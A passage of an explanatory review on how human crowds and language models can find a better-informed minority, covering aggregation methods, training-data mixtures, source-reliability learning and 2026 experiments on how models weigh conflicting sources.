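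Their second test used forecasts of European inflation and economic growth from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For inflation, a plain average of the six highest contributors did best, although the researchers chose six after trying many group sizes. Groups of fewer than three did worse than the average of everyone. For growth, the forecasters did worse than someone who gave every range of outcomes the same probability, and weighting them by contribution didn't change that. Selecting forecasters can't help when no minority is better informed. Being good at forecasting one subject was also a poor predictor of being good at the other, since only 27% of the forecasters improved the crowd's forecasts on both.

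### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that needs only one question, so it can be used when people have no track record. They argue that voting favours shallow information that everyone has over specialised knowledge that few people share, and that asking people how confident they are doesn't reliably fix this. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

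Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but on average they expect 75% to say so. "No" wins because it gets 40% of the votes, more than the 25% people expected. This is the correct answer, since the capital is Harrisburg.

To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not, but they don't know whether it is. A "yes" voter who puts the chance that it is the capital at two thirds expects ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60% = 80% to say yes. A "no" voter who puts it at a quarter expects 67.5%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% vote yes and 40% vote no, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67.5% = 75%.

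Each prediction is a mixture of 90% and 60%, so the average prediction falls between them. If the true answer is no, the actual share of people answering yes is 60%, which is below the average prediction. If the true answer is yes, the share is 90%, which is above it. Either way, more people give the true answer than the average prediction implies, even when most people get it wrong.

The argument works only if people answer honestly, each answer is more common when it is true than when it is false, and there are enough voters for chance not to matter. In this example, a random group of ten would pick the wrong answer about 17% of the time. People must also have a good idea of how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. If 30% of people believe a false rumour and everyone expects only 20% to believe it, the rumour is surprisingly popular and the method selects it.

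Nobody yet knows the answer to a forecasting question, so the method can at best reveal what today's evidence supports. In the earlier lawsuit example, the newspapers favoured the plaintiff, but the court filings showed a weakness that leaves such plaintiffs with a 30% chance of winning. If the few people who read the filings made "the plaintiff will lose" surprisingly popular, the method would have found the better-informed minority. But it would answer only that the plaintiff will lose, without giving a probability. Treating that answer as a 0% chance of winning gives an expected Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 expected from a forecast of 30%.

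In 2019, Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a related method that corrects the probability instead of choosing a side. Suppose everyone in the lawsuit example reads newspapers that point to 60%, and each person also reads a different part of the filings. The filings point to 30% on average, and people give the two sources equal weight, so the average forecast is 45%. When they predict the others' average, they count the newspapers again, because they know that everyone has read them. On average, they expect about 52.5%, halfway between 60% and their own 45%. The actual average is 7.5 points lower than people expected, so the method lowers it by another 7.5 points to 37.5%, which is closer to the 30% that the filings support.

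Market prices and community medians come without such predictions, so a language model usually can't apply either method to the forecasts it finds. A forecasting website could collect the predictions by adding a second question to its form.

### Superforecasters or subject experts?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that included the Mathematical Olympiad question, shows that it can be hard to tell which group is better informed. The superforecasters had a good claim because of their track records, as did the domain experts because they knew the subjects. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the results, found that the two groups had been almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions resolved by then, though they had made different mistakes.

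| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Four AI results, including the Olympiad | 9.7% on average | 24.6% on average |
| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 | Forecast $4.50 | Forecast $3.50 |
| Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 | Forecast 0.32 million | Forecast 0.60 million |

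The experts were closer on AI, and the superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Perhaps the experts expected faster progress in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen, but nobody could have known that in 2022. Even on the Olympiad, a forecaster who followed the experts would have given a 91% chance to an outcome that did not happen.

The Good Judgment Project found that its superforecasters' skill persisted, but they had no advantage in this contest. Their records came mostly from forecasting world events over months, while the questions in this contest were about technology over years. Taking the median forecast worked better than choosing among forecasters, improving on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. Extending current trends also beat the individual forecasters, so a language model should compare any group it might follow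 with a simple rule of that kind.

The organisers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whom to believe about risks to humanity by 2100. But the more accurate forecasters had no distinctive view of those risks, so their records could not settle the disagreement.

### Finding the right minority among models' answers

Developers face the same problem when several language models, or several runs of one model, give different answers. The usual solution is a majority vote. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show what the best weights would be if each model's accuracy were known and the models made their errors independently. For a question with two possible answers, a model that is right with probability *x* should get a weight of

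log(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better model should therefore outvote five of the weaker ones, but not six.

When nobody knows the right answers, developers can estimate accuracy from how often the models agree, which Ai and colleagues call second-order information. Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of two-answer questions, models 1 and 3 on 58%, and models 2 and 3 on 56%. If their errors are independent, doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two models' values of 2*x* − 1. These products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For model 1,

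(2*x* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64,

so *x* = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for model 2 and 0.6 for model 3. Nobody had to mark a single answer.

Ai and colleagues tested their methods on general-knowledge questions, preferences between AI answers, and data from a maternal health programme. All their methods beat majority voting, and weights based on estimated accuracy did best. The surprisingly popular rule did no better than a majority vote in their analysis. Ai and colleagues think this is because models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, so the rule has less to correct.

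That may be too optimistic for questions where models have learned the same popular error. If two models repeat the same misconception, the calculation above overestimates their accuracy because they often agree. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to models whose errors are not independent, but we can't tell from agreement alone whether two models share knowledge or a mistake.

Another approach is to train a model to read the competing answers and judge their reasoning. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, showed a small model eight attempted solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems and rewarded it for a correct final answer. They kept every set of attempts in which the most common answer was wrong, and added half as many sets in which it was right.

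On a 2025 mathematics competition, a single attempt was right 36% of the time, a majority vote 46% and the trained model 50%. At least one of the eight attempts was right 61% of the time, so the trained model closed about a quarter of the gap between the majority vote and that figure. Its advantage was largest when the attempts disagreed widely. Training it only on sets of attempts where the majority was wrong lowered its accuracy to 46%, probably because a model also has to learn when the majority is right.

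A better-informed minority is easier to pick out in mathematics than in forecasting, because a careful reader can check a proof and find the mistake, but nobody can check a forecast that way before the event. Alur and colleagues found that a model which reads several forecasts and writes its own can do worse than the plain average of those forecasts.

The training mix that Zhao and colleagues used would also harm forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated crowd gives 100 events an 80% chance, so 20 of them don't happen. Keeping those 20 "wrong" cases and adding half as many "right" ones leaves 30 events, of which 10 happened. A model trained on them would learn to answer 33% where the crowd's 80% was correct. Developers who want a model to recognise a better-informed minority have to choose its training questions by something they can see before the outcome is known, such as how widely the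 forecasts differ.

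## Can a model trained on popular opinion learn the better-informed view?

A language model is trained mostly to predict the next word of text by millions of writers who disagree with each other, without labels showing which of them were right. It can still learn the informed minority's view if informed people write enough about the topic, or if other text shows which sources are accurate. Otherwise it tends to learn the popular answer, even when that answer is wrong.

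### A mixture of writers

A model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often each continuation appears. Suppose *x* is a question and *y* is an answer to it. In the notation of Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, an ideal model gives the answer a probability of

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ *g*(*i* | *x*) *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*),

where *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that writer *i* gives that answer and *g*(*i* | *x*) is writer *i*'s share of the text on that question. The model therefore learns a mixture in which people count according to how much they write on a topic, whatever they know about it.

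Suppose 90 popular writers answer a yes/no question correctly 30% of the time, and ten informed writers answer it correctly 90% of the time. If they all write equally often, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 36% of their answers are right. A model that samples from this mixture is right 36% of the time, and one that always gives the most likely answer is wrong.

If each informed writer writes eight times as much as a popular one, the informed group produces 80 texts for every 90 popular ones. The right answer's share rises to (90 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.9) / 170 = 0.58, making it the most likely answer. This happens whenever each informed writer writes more than 4.5 times as much as a popular one. The informed group's answer can therefore become the most likely one even if the group writes less than half of the text, because its members agree with one another more than the popular writers do.

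### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define transcendence as a model outperforming every person whose work it learned from. They prove that plain imitation can't achieve this if everyone contributes equally on every question, because the model's average score is then the average of those people's scores, which is never higher than the best person's.

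A model can do better by sampling at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its more likely answers. At a temperature of 1, it gives each answer with its learned probability. At one half, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Near zero, it almost always gives the most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the writers.

Whether the vote helps depends on how the mistaken writers are split among wrong answers. The table uses the 36% from the example, first with one wrong answer and then with four equally common ones.

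| Probability of the right answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature ½ | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who is wrong gives the same answer | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong answers split evenly four ways | 36% | 56% | 100% |

Sampling at a low temperature removes scattered mistakes but makes a shared mistake worse. Yes/no questions are especially prone to shared mistakes because everyone who gets one wrong gives the same answer.

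Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on records of human games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at a rating of around 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions, where weak players often blunder.

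A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Players rated 1500 may share gaps in their understanding, and a vote among them can't correct the mistakes that result. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it firmly.

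Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with facts. They invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest, a small model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was only about as accurate as the experts.

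Real misconceptions are seldom random in this way. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training data, the wrong solutions contained random errors, while in the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

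A model that merely reproduced its training text would give the correct solution half of the total probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When they followed the false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, and models of up to three billion parameters stayed at about 50%. The model's preference then depended on which solutions were more common. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, it preferred the false one in 90% of pairs.

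Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier claim that models favour true answers more strongly when the false ones are harder to compress. Models slightly favoured the truth over one false rule of a different design, so they may resist some consistent errors. But these results give no reason to expect that next-word training will teach a model to discount a popular misconception merely because it is false.

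### When knowledge and volume go together

Even when many people share an error, a model can learn the better-informed view if those people write less about the topic than the people who know better. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. A lawyer comments on law more often than a doctor does, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes about law will mostly imitate lawyers.

For two writers, A and B, they prove that a model which samples from the mixture can beat both only if

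E[(*r*(A, *x*) − *r*(B, *x*)) × (*g*(A | *x*) − *g*(B | *x*))] > 0,

where *r*(A, *x*) is A's expected score on question *x* and E is the average over the test questions. In words, each writer must tend to write more than the other on the questions they answer better. The proof is short. The mixture beats A only if the average of *g*(B | *x*) × (*r*(B, *x*) − *r*(A, *x*)) is positive, and it beats B only if the same expression with A and B exchanged is positive. Adding the two gives the condition.

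Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time on law and 30% on medicine, a doctor is right 30% of the time on law and 90% on medicine, and a test covers both subjects equally. Each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject and the other writes the rest, answers sampled from the combined text score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, better than either person. If they write equal amounts on both subjects, the sampled answers score 60%.

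The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one person is right 90% of the time on everything, another is right 30% of the time, and the better one writes 80% of the text, the condition holds but the mixture is right only 78% of the time. An informed minority on a single topic is closer to this case. A model that samples its answers can approach such a minority's accuracy but can't exceed it, though a model that always gives its most likely answer may.

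To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert a specialty. When a fact came up, an expert who was right about a share *s* of that subject wrote it down with probability

α*s* + (1 − α).

Although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, models trained on enough experts answered almost perfectly. Accuracy rose with α, which measures how closely experts keep to their own subjects. Experts who know nothing about a subject never write about it when α is 1, but they still write down a fifth of their false beliefs about it when α is 0.8, the lowest value in the experiment.

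The learning task in this experiment was probably easier than learning from real text. From Abreu and colleagues' description, the software seems to have generated each expert's false beliefs separately, so the experts would have tended to make different mistakes. When a misconception is popular, many writers make the same mistake, and the informed writers have to outweigh all of them combined.

### Who writes most about a topic?

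Informed writers probably dominate topics that few other people have reason to discuss, such as the procedure of an appeals court or the small print of a bond. They are probably outnumbered on elections, wars and famous trials, where anyone can have an opinion. Many popular forecasting questions are about these widely discussed topics, though the answer may depend on a detail that few people discuss.

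The wording of a prompt also matters, because *x* stands for everything the model has been given, not only the question. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group writers who share beliefs and a style, infer from the prompt which group is writing, and continue in the same manner. A question phrased like a court filing may therefore draw more on lawyers' writing than the same question phrased like a forum post. But untruthful writers can easily imitate a style, and a model that recognised truthful writers only by their tone would also treat a well-written press release as truthful.

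When writers have a stake in a question, how much they write is no longer a good sign of how much they know. A company defending a lawsuit or a union threatening a strike has good reason to write a lot about the dispute. In the earlier example, 99 of the 170 texts gave the right answer because the informed writers wrote more. A press office could put the wrong answer in the majority by adding 29 texts that give it. Each time a news site repeats a press release, the release also gains weight in the mixture, even though the repetition adds no new evidence.

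A model trained on a false claim can also pick up its slant without repeating its details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models said that people had been arrested for arson even when their answers did not repeat the posts' inflated number of arrests. The misleading wording had this effect even when the number in the training text stayed at 24.

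### Learning which source to believe

If one newspaper's reports keep matching other documents and a second newspaper's don't, a model could predict text better by relying on the first than by only counting how many texts make each claim. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of context* (2023), using 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions, which agreed with one source or the other. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-3 about the remaining 20, for which it had only the two conflicting accounts.

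| How often TechNews had matched the unattributed descriptions | How often GPT-3 gave TechNews's answer for new chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 learned which source to follow, and a few errors by that source made little difference. However, the task only required recalling a description, and early attempts to make the model act on the better source's descriptions were inconclusive.

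Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's record also changes what a model absorbs from it later. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model saw statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings that served as source labels. It also saw separate questions and answers about xyz. Statements with one label always fitted the answers, and statements with the other label never did.
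2. The model saw statements about new aliases under both labels, with no questions and answers. This time all the statements were true.

Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about the new aliases that had come with the reliable label. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the labels differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. The effect was small, became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains such results as a kind of inference, in which the model in effect adopts the view of a source's reliability that best fits the rest of its training data.

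Trust of this kind can also spread errors. When the labels were right for 95% of the aliases, the model absorbed false statements with the trusted label more than true statements with the distrusted one. A model could learn the rare mistakes of a reliable expert source in the same way.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better with a label it had never seen than with the one that had proved reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and it didn't happen when the model trained on everything in a single stage. The model may have learned mostly to ignore the bad source. The data were also artificial, and the researchers leave it to later work to look for the effect in the text that real models train on.

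### Putting the source on the page

In those experiments, every statement from a source carried a label. Most training text has no source labels, but developers can add them during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address in front of it during training, except in the last 10%, so that the model would also work without addresses. Models with 600 million to eight billion parameters all improved. Adding a suitable address to a prompt, even an invented one, could also steer the model's behaviour. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the labels helped mainly by identifying which documents came from the same place. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) likewise found that models learned more quickly to predict text when its web address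 came first.

Labels can help a model learn faster without improving its judgement about sources. In the mixture, a label changes *x*. If the prompt included the address of one of the ten informed writers, the model in the first example would give the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 36%. Without an address, the probability would return to 36%, because the mixture of all the writers is unchanged. Someone would have to identify the better-informed minority to know which address to supply. Labels might still help with unlabelled questions by making a source's record easier to learn, as in the experiments with aliases, but faster training doesn't show that this happens.

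### What became of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether models repeat popular errors. It has 817 questions written to catch common misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if the larger models were simply better at imitating what people write.

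That pattern has since disappeared. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the test's makers, reports that more capable models now tend to score higher. On a new two-choice version of the test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, was probably close to human accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from post-training, in which developers train a model to give helpful and truthful answers. Models with only pretraining, the earlier phase, scored well below chat models of similar general ability, although they too now improved with size.

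Scores on the older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA are hard to interpret because the answers themselves contain clues. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple set of rules could choose the right answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

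More pretraining also does not steadily teach a model to separate what is true from what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of claims that were obviously true or obviously false, then tested the models on misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and judging them by whether they sounded true.

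The progress on TruthfulQA is probably due in part to the choice of questions. When a misconception is famous enough to appear in a test, informed people have usually written many articles correcting it. On such topics, the better-informed view may already be the most likely answer in the training text.

### From facts to forecasts

A model making a forecast can rarely learn from text that corrects the crowd's mistake. When a crowd is wrong about a pending lawsuit, for example, articles explaining why mostly appear after the verdict. A model can still use older knowledge, such as how often appeals succeed, and the view of informed writers may well have prevailed on that subject. But it has to apply that knowledge to a case that nobody has written about correctly yet.

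Reaching the better-informed view often means combining facts known to different people. In another of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, each question required two facts, and no single expert knew both. A model got 34% of these questions right when it answered immediately, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote down the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. Forecasting agents reason at length before they answer, so their answers don't depend only on the mix of views in their training text.

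Majority voting carries over less well to forecasting, because a forecast is a number and the most common number may not be the best. In the earlier lawsuit example, the newspapers pointed to 60% and the court filings to 30%. If 90 writers say 60% and ten informed writers say 30%, each writing eight times as much, the most likely number in the text is still 60%, but the average is 46%. Compared with forecasting the correct 30%, forecasting 60% adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score, while forecasting the average adds only 0.025. A model with only this text to learn from would therefore forecast better by averaging many samples at ordinary temperature than by giving its single most likely answer. Averaging would still leave more than half of the crowd's error.

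Learning whom to trust may carry over better to forecasting, since news archives contain both predictions and reports of what happened. Those reports could teach a model which commentators tend to be right, much as the unattributed descriptions in the chatbot experiment taught the model which source to trust. But when a source was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 followed it in 92% of new cases. That is sensible when the task is to name one answer, but a forecaster who knows nothing else should give the source's answer a probability of 75%. Outcome training teaches this more directly because it scores the probability itself.

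A model's answers to factual questions are also an unreliable guide to how much a popular error will affect its forecasts. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models heavily on false documents, and the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the choice that matched the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents, though their play got worse by more than those choices explain. A model that repeats a misconception may therefore forecast better than its answers suggest, and a developer who corrects those answers can't assume that the forecasts have improved.

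## Do models give more weight to reliable sources when sources disagree?

A forecasting agent often finds pages that contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites Liu's earlier finding that searches brought up contradictory evidence for 25% of factual questions, even when the questions were unambiguous. The agent then has to decide which pages to believe, and what it learned in training about who tends to be right helps only if it affects that decision.

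Three experiments from 2026 tested how models decide. All three used invented cases, so the models could not already know the answers.

### Official names, popularity and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied 13 open (publicly downloadable) models from 2024 and 2025. They showed each model two tables about the same fictional person, company or building. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

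The researchers first showed each model two conflicting tables without sources. They then attributed each table to an invented government office, newspaper, social media account or named individual, and measured how much the model's answer changed. For example, if a model gave one date a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when that date was attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media account, the registry's advantage was 15 percentage points. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because many models favour an answer based only on its position.

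All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one marked as having none. Their combined ranking put government offices first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models ranked both government offices and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts.

The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models weren't just reacting to big numbers. Academic titles made only a small difference.

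These preferences would sometimes help an informed minority and sometimes hurt it. A civil registry is more likely than a stranger online to have someone's date of birth right. But a follower count mostly reflects what the crowd thinks of a source, and people who know a lot about a pending lawsuit may have few followers. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters were volunteers without official positions, so a model that relied on this ranking would put them at the bottom.

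Repetition could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government office against social media accounts and varied how the accounts' claim appeared.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |

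In the first and third arrangements, all 13 models sided with social media. In the second, they stayed with the government office.

Siding with two accounts against one office can be sensible. Suppose only two dates are possible, the office is right 90% of the time, each account is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds are then 4 × 4 = 16 to 9 in favour of the accounts' date, a probability of 64%. But by this reasoning the models should also have switched when both names appeared above a single table, because the evidence was the same. One account that posts its table twice has still made only one report, so its date has a probability of about 31%.

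Goldman warns against counting a report that merely repeats another as a second report. In forecasting, starting from even odds, this mistake could turn a justified forecast of 75% into 90%, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225.

Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, worked better. They took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and kept an unaltered copy as a teacher. Let *T*(*u*) be the teacher's answer probabilities when each table appears once. Let *S*(*u*) be the trained model's probabilities for the same prompt, and *S*(*r*) its probabilities when one table appears twice. Training minimised

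0.2 × D(*T*(*u*), *S*(*u*)) + 0.8 × D(*T*(*u*), *S*(*r*)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Both terms pull the model towards the answer the teacher gave without any repetition.

The researchers trained the model on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government offices and social media accounts, with a prompt about credibility added. Originally, repeating an unsourced claim moved the model 45.9 points away from the government office's claim. After training, repetition moved it only 9.6 points, 79% less. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government office.

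This method makes a model's preferences consistent but no more accurate, because it treats the teacher's ranking as correct. It might also teach a model to discount a second witness who investigated separately but reports the same thing in the same words.

### A lone dissenter who describes a method

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, study a situation closer to that of an informed minority, in which one person disagrees with a consensus. They showed six models workplace chats in which four sources estimated the same number, and asked for a best estimate. The chats were about a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease.

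In one version, a senior partner, a bank and a customer put retention at 85%, 82% and 80%, while an analyst put it at 49%. The Source Preference Index measures how far the model moves from the others towards the dissenter:

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others).

A model scores 0 if it follows the consensus and 1 if it adopts the dissenter's number. Here the dissenter says 49% and the other three average 82.3%, so an estimate of 69% would score (69 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.40.

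In some versions, the analyst gave only a number from "my churn model". In others, the analyst described 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts and gave a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%. Adding the method and valid statistics raised the index by 0.45 on average, and by 0.24 to 0.67 in individual models. Technical jargon that didn't suit the problem had little effect.

It is reasonable to give more weight to an analyst who has studied 2,400 accounts than to a partner with a hunch. The models did not automatically side with a three-to-one majority, which is encouraging if they should follow a better-informed minority. But the chats had no right answer, so the index cannot measure whether following the analyst made the estimates more accurate.

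The models were much worse at detecting whether the analyst's statistics made sense. In another version, the confidence interval ran from 48.97% to 49.03%, a width of 0.06 percentage points. That is impossible with 2,400 accounts, because sampling error alone should make the interval about four points wide. On average, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method still increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

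All six models could spot this flaw. When Pradhan and Goley showed them the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim, so asking for a review seems to make models look for faults. In the advertising example, the models identified the flaw, an impossibly small *p*-value, at most 23% of the time, so they mostly lacked the ability to catch that mistake.

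In the group chat, models often missed the flaw or noticed it but proceeded anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated retention at 52% to 55%.

To look for an explanation, Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. A classifier trained to tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones in one subject also worked in the others. A classifier trained to tell valid numbers from impossible ones worked when the models read the claim alone, but did barely better than guessing when they read the group chat. The researchers suggest that models learn to associate descriptions of methods with good sources, but don't learn to discount impossible statistics because these rarely appear in published text. This is plausible, but they did not test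 it.

They also tried adding instructions. A general request to check that each source's statistics were consistent mostly made the models more doubtful of sources, whether or not the statistics were valid. It lowered GPT-5.4's index by 0.19 for impossible statistics and by 0.15 for valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, with falls of 0.24 and 0.05. A more detailed checklist included comparing the width of each interval with the sample size.

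| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

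Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because the models that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. That seems too pessimistic, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. The bigger problem is that the checklist's writer has to know beforehand which kinds of mistake to look for.

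Disclosing a source's interest in the matter hardly changed the models' estimates, moving the index by 0.018 on average and by 0.056 when the analyst stood alone. The disclosures were subtle, such as a remark that a customer was building a similar product in-house. A plainer warning might have had more effect, though real sources seldom state their motives plainly. The Opus agent made a similar mistake in the Nigerian strike question when it took a union president's threat at face value.

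### Recognising a better record and using it

Neither of those experiments gave the models a source's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of expertise. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) included track records in 500 cases where two sources disagree, for example about which cabinet holds a reference binder. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier checks and the other in four of eight.

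In separate requests, they asked 13 models which source had the better record and which cabinet the evidence favoured. They then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged and asked again. The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The last column shows how much more often a model chose a source's answer when that source had the better record than when it had the worse one.

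| Model | Named the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

Eight of the 13 models named the better source at least 98.8% of the time. The five that did worse all had 14 billion parameters or fewer. But models that were equally good at recognising the better record differed widely in whether they used it. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time the sources' records were swapped, and Qwen3.8-27B never did.

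Zhang and colleagues don't count either choice as correct, because the cases don't establish which answer is true. But if the two reports are the only evidence, a model should choose the answer from the source with the better record. A source that is right seven times out of eight multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.875 / 0.125 = 7, while one that is right half the time doesn't change them. The better source's answer therefore has a probability of 87.5%, or 80% after adding one success and one failure to each record, a common correction for small samples.

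Someone who has to pick one answer should therefore switch every time, as GPT-6 Sol did, but a forecaster should move only from about 20% to 80%. GPT-6 Sol only had to pick an answer in the experiment, so the results cannot show whether it would stop at 80% or go almost to certainty.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models can tell when several reports share one origin. In the first version, one speaker passed on an original record, such as a photograph or a log entry. In the second, the same speaker repeated it. In the third, a second speaker passed on the same record, and in the fourth, the second speaker passed on a separate record. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the share of answers that agreed with the report.

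| Model | Same speaker repeats the record | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |

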